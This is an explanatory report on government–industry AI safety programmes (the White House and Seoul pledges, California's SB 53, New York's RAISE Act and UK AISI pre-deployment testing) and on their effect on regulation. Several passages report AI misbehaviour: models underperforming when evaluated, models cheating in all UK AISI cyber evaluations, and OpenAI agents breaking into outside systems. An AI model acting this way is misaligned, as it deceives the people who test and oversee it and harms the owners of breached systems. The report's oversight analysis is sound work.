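# Joint government and industry programmes for AI testing, information sharing and transparency, and their effect on regulation

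## Kinds of joint AI programme and how they could affect regulation

In joint AI programmes, governments and AI companies work together on the risks of advanced AI, mostly without being legally required to. Companies give officials early access to their models, exchange information about threats and incidents, and publish accounts of their safety practices. The first major programme dates from July 2023, when the White House obtained safety promises from leading developers. Since then, the European Union, South Korea, California and New York have passed laws that cover some of the same issues. It is unclear whether the programmes shaped those laws, held back stricter ones or had no effect on legislation.

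The programmes mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. As the technology advances, a model that counts as frontier one year may not count the next. Lawmakers have tended to want a measurable criterion, and have used the amount of computation that goes into training. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, by Partnership on AI, compares eight policy frameworks and lists a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations for the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, used a figure ten times higher. Binding limits of this sort, whether in statutes, regulations or official orders, are called guardrails.

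### What each side knows, gains and risks

Developers know far more about their models than any government does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, they know what data they used, what safety problems came up in development and how a model performed on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. They have some good reasons for withholding information, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but they can also do so to conceal the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot rebuild a frontier model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies also have more capable internal models than anything on sale.

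Regulators face a nearly circular problem with those internal models. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), an agency needs to know a model's training computation, capabilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but it has no authority to demand those facts until it has done so.

A company has inside knowledge of its models, but readers have reason to discount what it says about its own product. Outside assessors may be free of that conflict of interest, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they often lack the access they would need to judge the risk. Cooperation lends the company some credibility and gives officials early notice of new developments. It also eases the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Rules based on limited evidence may be useless or harmful, while waiting for better evidence may leave the public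 unprotected.

Companies and officials face different risks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or giving competitors an advantage. One remedy is a safe harbour, which is legal protection from penalty or liability for those who share information or follow an agreed practice. Officials risk depending on companies for information they cannot check, when those companies have a stake in what the officials conclude.

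### Testing, information sharing and transparency

Joint programmes perform three functions, and many perform more than one.

In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company evaluate a model before the public can use it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does this with models that developers give it voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that such tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that in experiments models sometimes underperform when they are being evaluated.

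Information sharing is the continuing exchange of findings about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. In March 2025, for example, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three categories of safety information with one another. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. It distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority about a specific event, usually because the law requires it.

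In transparency programmes, companies publish information. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, developers promised to make public how they set risk thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed them. They usually do this through a frontier safety framework, a company's written policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under a typical clause, the company will add security measures and restrict access if a model can meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon.

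### From pledge to co-regulation

Programmes also differ in how firmly they bind a company. The loosest kind is the voluntary commitment, a public promise to a government that no law requires the company to make or keep. The White House commitments of 2023 are the standard example, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) could score the signatories only on what they had made public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that such pledges are weak because the companies define the risks, choose the tests, interpret the results and can revise the promise on their own.

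A signed agreement is firmer, though the parties enter it voluntarily. It names them and specifies who may see what, and for which purpose. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, tests developers' models under such agreements.

In co-regulation, the firmest kind of joint programme, a law sets the duties and industry helps to write the detailed ways of meeting them. The EU's AI Act works largely like this, and public authorities enforce it. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposed an American variant that would pair a public-private standards body with a market for audits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the committee writing technical standards for the AI Act draws its members largely from industry, and that the European Commission may issue its own specifications only if that process fails. Unlike a voluntary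 pledge, which binds nobody, a standard that companies help to draft may settle what a legal duty means in practice.

### Five ways a programme could affect later rules

Lawmakers who need a text may copy one that companies have already accepted, turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty. This is known as codification. Good evidence of copying would be an unusual phrase, threshold or list that appears first in the programme's documents and then in the bill, ideally with a drafter who can say where it came from. General similarity is much weaker evidence. Partnership on AI found that the same few items, including technical documentation and incident reports, recurred across its eight frameworks, so a programme and a bill may both include incident reports without one having copied the other. An older common source would count against copying, as would a bill whose main duties have no counterpart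 in the programme.

Officials may also learn enough from a programme to regulate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers need to know how companies use models internally before they can make informed recommendations about that use, and voluntary disclosure is one way to find out. Evidence of such learning would be a rule based on facts officials could have obtained only through the programme, or an agency's request for a particular power after it ran into the limits of voluntary access. The claim that officials learned from the programme fails if the findings never left the testing body, or if the same facts were already in published research.

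Forestalling is the use of a voluntary programme to delay, weaken or avoid binding rules. Political scientists sometimes call this "preemption", but it is different from federal preemption, in which federal law displaces US state laws. The best evidence that forestalling can happen comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, and found that fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stringent regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In a theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation likewise causes delay, though it saves administrative costs.

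The findings are mixed. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reported two studies in which announced changes to corporate practice could raise public support for legislation, depending on people's politics, perhaps because the announcement suggests that the issue needs a rule. All of this work concerns attitudes or theory, so it shows that forestalling is possible but not whether it happened in a given case. Evidence that it did would include legislators citing the programme as their reason for dropping a bill, or company lobbyists offering it as a substitute. If the bill went ahead anyway, or never had the votes, the programme is unlikely to have forestalled it.

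Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators favour the interests of the regulated industry over those of the public. A joint programme could lead to capture by making officials rely on company expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) regards this reliance as a special danger where technology moves fast and industry knows much more than its regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is less concerned about capture, arguing that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors and that many other interest groups could sway an AI regulator. This is a fair answer to the classic theory of capture, in which established firms seek heavy rules to block newcomers, but it does not address the possibility that companies want weak rules. Proving capture requires showing that a result harms the public and tracing it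 to an industry intervention. Evidence against capture includes rules that passed despite industry opposition and rules that independent groups wanted for their own reasons.

In the last case, the influence runs in the opposite direction, and government turns voluntary access into control. The result is de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government approval before releasing a model although no law requires it. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* still maintained that no institution could compel a frontier developer to delay or withdraw a model. By mid-June, according to the Brennan Center (2026), the US government had barred foreigners from using a new Anthropic model. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, says the federal framework that followed is voluntary "in name only". Evidence for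 that view would include companies delaying releases until an official approves them, or penalties for a company that declines to take part. If a company declined, released its model and faced no consequences, that would be strong evidence against it.

### What experts said about capture in early 2024

The fullest study of how capture might work in AI policy is by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They held 17 semi-structured interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of those ten in Europe. The team approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of influence mechanisms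 and asked which mattered most in current AI policy. These came up most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem or supply the default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and meet policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
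| Status | Policymakers defer to people with technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the most directly relevant to joint programmes. One think-tank executive worried that company safety policies and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may like their existing practices to become law, because they avoid new compliance costs while their competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful, and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

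Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all; only three interviews touched on companies using policy to affect competition. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. These opinions date from early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The sample was small and not random, and the counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how often it works.

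Later studies have used documents instead. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of what they class as capture in 100 news articles about four policy events between 2023 and 2025, most commonly the argument that regulation stifles innovation. They counted reported conduct and did not trace whether any rule changed as a result. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments to US agencies on AI and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters once comment length was held constant. They found little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control of the information regulators use, though public comments do not show what happens in private meetings.

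### Why influence is hard to prove

A joint programme and a later law that resembles it may have a common cause. For example, a serious cyberattack by criminals using an AI model might prompt the leading companies to agree within weeks to share threat information, and prompt the legislature to make such sharing compulsory a year later. Public pressure can also produce both without any single incident. In other cases the prospect of a law causes the programme, because companies that see the law coming may sign up early to what they expect it to contain.

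Daniel Carpenter notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) that it is hard to show that regulatory capture exists, let alone to what degree, despite generations of work that found correlations in agency decisions and legislation. Similarly, Tran and colleagues note that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

Three kinds of evidence can help show whether a programme influenced regulation in the AI cases. Timing can rule out influence, since a programme cannot have shaped a text that legislators finished before the programme began, but it can hardly prove influence. Shared wording is stronger evidence, provided the wording is distinctive and the two texts did not both take it from an earlier source. Testimony and drafting records come closest to direct proof, because they can show who proposed a clause and why the drafters kept it. They still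 need care, because companies and officials both have reasons to exaggerate a programme's success, and an official citation may be little more than courtesy or legal caution. In a study of 854 US federal rules that Tran and colleagues describe, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

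## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges and the state laws that followed

The White House pledges of July 2023 were eight promises, made initially by seven companies. A larger and more international group made further promises around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. California enacted its law in September 2025, and New York enacted its law in December 2025.

### What the companies promised the White House

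The first seven companies to sign the White House pledge were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the companies promised. They would red-team all major new models, meaning that their own staff and outside experts would deliberately try to make the models misbehave. They would pay particular attention to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and whether a model could copy itself. They would also share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

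On security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who found weaknesses. On transparency, they promised to publish a report on the capabilities, limitations and safety tests of each significant new model, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The last two promises were looser. The companies would research societal risks such as bias, and use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

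Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this wording exempted companies behind the frontier almost entirely. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The document described the pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. It included no penalties and no system for checking what the companies did.

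### How well the companies kept those promises

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues made the most thorough assessment, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Each of the 16 companies got a point for an indicator only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

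The average was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, the last to sign, came bottom with 13%, and the other nine scored between 37% and 53%. Results also varied widely from one promise to another:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
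| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for weight security because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the table. The top score partly results from the scoring method, which automatically gave companies that make no audio or images the points for those categories. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

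A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some points were also easy to earn. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

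A larger limitation is that the study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The original seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, a good part of their high scores reflects what they would have done anyway.

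### A short-lived duty to report

The first binding rule came three months after the first pledges. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its red-team tests. It thus made reporting mandatory on two subjects of the July pledges, testing and weight security.

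The administration that secured the pledges also issued the executive order, and in July 2023 it had already announced that it would take further executive action and seek bipartisan legislation. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the pledges with the order, but the timing suggests that they did not make the White House less willing to regulate.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the federal duty to report, but the companies' pledges to the federal government remained because, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid them. No state replaced the reporting duty for the next eight months.

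### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. Four more joined later.

These companies repeated most of the White House promises and added a more demanding one, that each would publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, a company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable", explain how it chose them and give examples. It also had to describe the safeguards that would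 keep risk below those thresholds. If no safeguards could do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Many signatories missed the deadline or part of the promise. Just after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component. The best later count comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published frameworks as of December 2025, all signatories. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six other signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

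By the usual count, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework. The number could be 13, because the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) counts Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having published one. It could also be far lower, depending on what a framework has to contain. In METR's classification, nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. The Seoul text called for all three, but only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) include them all.

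The summit may still have led companies to adopt frameworks sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, noted that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks during 2025, the year of the deadline. But METR had already proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September, eight months before the Seoul summit.

### California's SB 53

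California also began work on a law before the Seoul pledges. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts for an alternative.

In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took no position on any bill but set out principles based on the motto "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that, under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get the means to check the companies' claims. The disclosures should also help lawmakers decide what further rules they need.

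In July Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill he already had before the legislature, to put those principles into effect. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025).

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious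 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and forbids materially false statements about such risks. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

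### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The version it passed was stricter than SB 53 and would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

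Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI safety and transparency bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on a rewrite. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the text with California's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between technology industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails.

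The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does go beyond SB 53 in a few places:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
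| Reporting an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Same |
| Registration | None | File a disclosure statement, including major owners, and renew it every two years |
| Who runs it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
| Power to add reporting duties | None for the office | The office may add reporting and publication duties |
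| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a similar law that also requires large developers to have an independent compliance audit every year, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### Following one duty from Seoul into state law

The Seoul text and both statutes call for publishing a safety framework, so comparing them shows how a voluntary promise became law.

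| Part of the duty | Seoul, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish by the French summit | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish | Same, but describe each topic "in detail" |
| Thresholds | Say when a risk becomes intolerable, with reasons, examples and outside input | Describe how the company defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | As SB 53 |
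| Risk that stays too high | Do not develop or deploy | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy | As SB 53 |
| Outside assessors | Consider their results as appropriate | Describe how the company uses them | As SB 53 |
| Unreleased model weights | Put robust security controls in place | Describe the cybersecurity practices that protect them | As SB 53 |
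| Internal use of models | No separate mention | Describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from it | As SB 53 |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Publish them within 30 days, with a justification | As SB 53 |
| Breach | No penalty | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Both statutes kept the framework's general structure of thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, weight security and internal governance, and made it more binding. In California, a large developer risks a lawsuit if it publishes no framework or departs from the one it has, whereas ignoring the Seoul deadline risked bad publicity. The statutes also apply to companies that never signed the pledges.

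The legislators left out the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot reduce. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it considers risk when deciding whether to release a model, but a company could comply by describing a very permissive process. New York's legislature had voted for a provision much closer to the Seoul commitment, but the rewrite of the bill removed it. The laws also omit the obligation to involve governments in setting thresholds.

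The missing promise to halt can still bind a company indirectly. If a company's own framework includes that commitment, the duty to comply with the framework makes it enforceable. METR counted nine companies with a halting condition for deployment, although some may be too small to meet the $500 million test. The strength of the legal duty therefore depends on what each company has chosen to write in its framework.

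### Did the pledges cause the laws?

The best evidence of influence is in the findings of SB 53 itself. California's legislature declared that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so reporting had to become mandatory. New York's legislature adopted almost the same paragraph. By their own account, lawmakers were codifying a voluntary practice. They treated the practice as a reason to act and its gaps as the problem to fix, which counts against the view that voluntary commitments forestalled regulation, at least in these two states.

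The state laws also share some wording with the pledges. The 2023 White House text referred to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and the Seoul text repeated the phrase exactly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require cybersecurity practices for "unreleased model weights". That phrase is fairly distinctive, though it could have come from a company framework or an earlier bill. The definition of a frontier model has a different origin. Its phrase "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" matches Biden's revoked order, which was binding, and appears in neither set of pledges.

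The pledges play a smaller part in the drafting history. Neither statute mentions the White House commitments or Seoul. SB 53's findings credit the California expert group, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributes the July amendments to the group's recommendations. A committee analysis by the California Legislature (2025) likewise describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's report, and as much narrower than SB 1047. A California Legislature floor analysis lists three advocacy groups, and no AI companies, as the bill's official sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

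SB 1047, which included a compulsory safety protocol, was already in the California legislature three months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledges cannot have given the state the idea of legislating. Several of SB 53's main duties, such as reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, have no counterpart in either set of pledges.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 on the grounds that it would formalise what leading developers already did. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Offering participation in other programmes as a substitute for a state duty is close to forestalling regulation, and the attempt largely failed. SB 53 allows a federal standard to replace the state's incident reporting only if that standard is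 at least as strict, and it has no such exemption for the framework it requires.

On this evidence, California would probably have passed some frontier AI law without the pledges. The pledges and the frameworks that grew out of them gave legislators practices they could describe as normal and then require. That probably made a transparency law easier to pass than a second attempt at SB 1047, although no legislator's testimony confirms it.

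### Locking in what industry had already accepted

Observers disagree about whether this kind of codification does much good. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 puts into law what major companies already claim to do, so it does more to put companies on an equal footing than to create new duties. A critic could argue further that if lawmakers start from existing practice, companies in effect decide in advance how strict the law will be, and anything they never adopted looks extreme by comparison. In early 2024, experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried about this kind of agenda-setting.

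New York's experience best supports the criticism. Legislators there had passed a limit on releases, but a law modelled on California's disclosure law, SB 53, then replaced it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying had already shaped SB 53 and that the bill lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. The Illinois audit requirement is evidence against the criticism, because it shows that a state can start from the same template and add to it. Illinois added outside audits, which the White House accord of September 2026 also addressed.

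Defenders reply that a company under commercial pressure may drop an expensive voluntary test or stop publishing results, and that its rivals may then feel free to do the same. Anthropic used this argument when it endorsed SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, also considers mandated transparency the right place to start. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says an advantage of such laws is that they hold developers to their safety commitments.

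The reply is right about complete withdrawal, but SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives a reason. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse changes in the new version. The law makes such changes public but leaves critics, customers and later legislators to object to them.

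Legal liability could also make frameworks vaguer, because a company can face a penalty for crossing a precise threshold but has little to fear if it only promises to act "as appropriate". The evidence so far is mixed. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but these frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

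### SB 53 in its first year

By early December 2026 no enforcement case under SB 53 had become public, though there had been accusations. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said that the relevant wording was ambiguous. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. It adds that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release.

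Google faced a similar question the same month, when it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, the company said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Whether that satisfies the framework depends on what counts as an increase in the model's performance. No court will decide this until the attorney general brings a case.

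The law has also failed to cover events of the kind it was meant to address. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and that Wiener called the omission a mistake. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody must qualify another way, for example as part of a catastrophe costing more than $1 billion, or because the model deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs better incident information, a stronger system of outside evaluation and a response to AI that automates AI research.

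### Federal attempts to displace state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The California, New York and Illinois laws all remained on the books in late 2026.

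Congress could act through the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In the same week, a frontier developer published its own blueprint for "reverse federalism", which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses. The plan would have Congress copy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law into federal law and then stop states from adding to them.

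That proposal strengthens the lock-in argument. When one state passes a transparency law, another can go further, as Illinois did. A federal law with the same content plus preemption would prevent this for as long as the preemption lasted. It would also extend the framework duty nationwide, which no state can do, so the effect on safety would depend on how much Congress added and how readily it would revisit the subject.

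In early December 2026 the federal draft had not been introduced, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California legislators opened their new session with bills on self-improving AI and on independent oversight of frontier developers. Parts of these bills go well beyond the 2023 and 2024 pledges, and the federal draft could conflict with some of them if Congress passed it as written.

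## Britain's AI Security Institute and the promised AI bill

While California and New York were turning company pledges into disclosure laws, Britain relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) before deployment. In 2024 a new government promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but more than two years later the institute still had no legal right to access those models.

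### From the Bletchley summit to a testing institute

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. A government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding began hiring staff for this research. That November, Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. At the summit, leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security and public safety. They left open how long a test would last, which version of a model the testers would see and what would happen if the testers found something alarming.

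According to UK AISI, the institute had begun testing unreleased systems by February 2024 and had more than 30 technical researchers by May. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or free speech. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

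UK AISI has grown without gaining new powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. It also cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, listed both gaps in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026.

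### How a government tests an unreleased model

The company and the institute first agree on the scope of the test, including which version of the model the testers will see and for how long. Time is often the hardest part to agree on, because the company has to fit the test into its launch schedule. Haven (2024) points out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that continuing dialogue makes a test more thorough but requires more resources from both sides than handing over a model.

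Testers usually work through a private connection to a nearly finished model and do not receive its weights. For some tests of what the model can do, they also need it without its normal protections, because they learn little about whether it could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute can, as a trusted partner, disable the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Testers leave the filters on when they want to measure how well the filters work.

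The two sides also choose the risk areas. UK AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to act as an autonomous agent, and the strength of safeguards. The institute has since added questions about models' own conduct, such as whether they would sabotage safety research.

In the evaluations, testers ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. They also give it software tools and long tasks inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. They test its safeguards with prompts designed to defeat them, and they give older models the same tasks to see what is new. Much of this testing runs on Inspect, a free program that UK AISI released in 2024 and several other national institutes now use.

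Test scores can be misleading, so testers have to read records of what a model did as well as count its successes. UK AISI found that agents' measured capability changes when testers let them use more computing power, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations.

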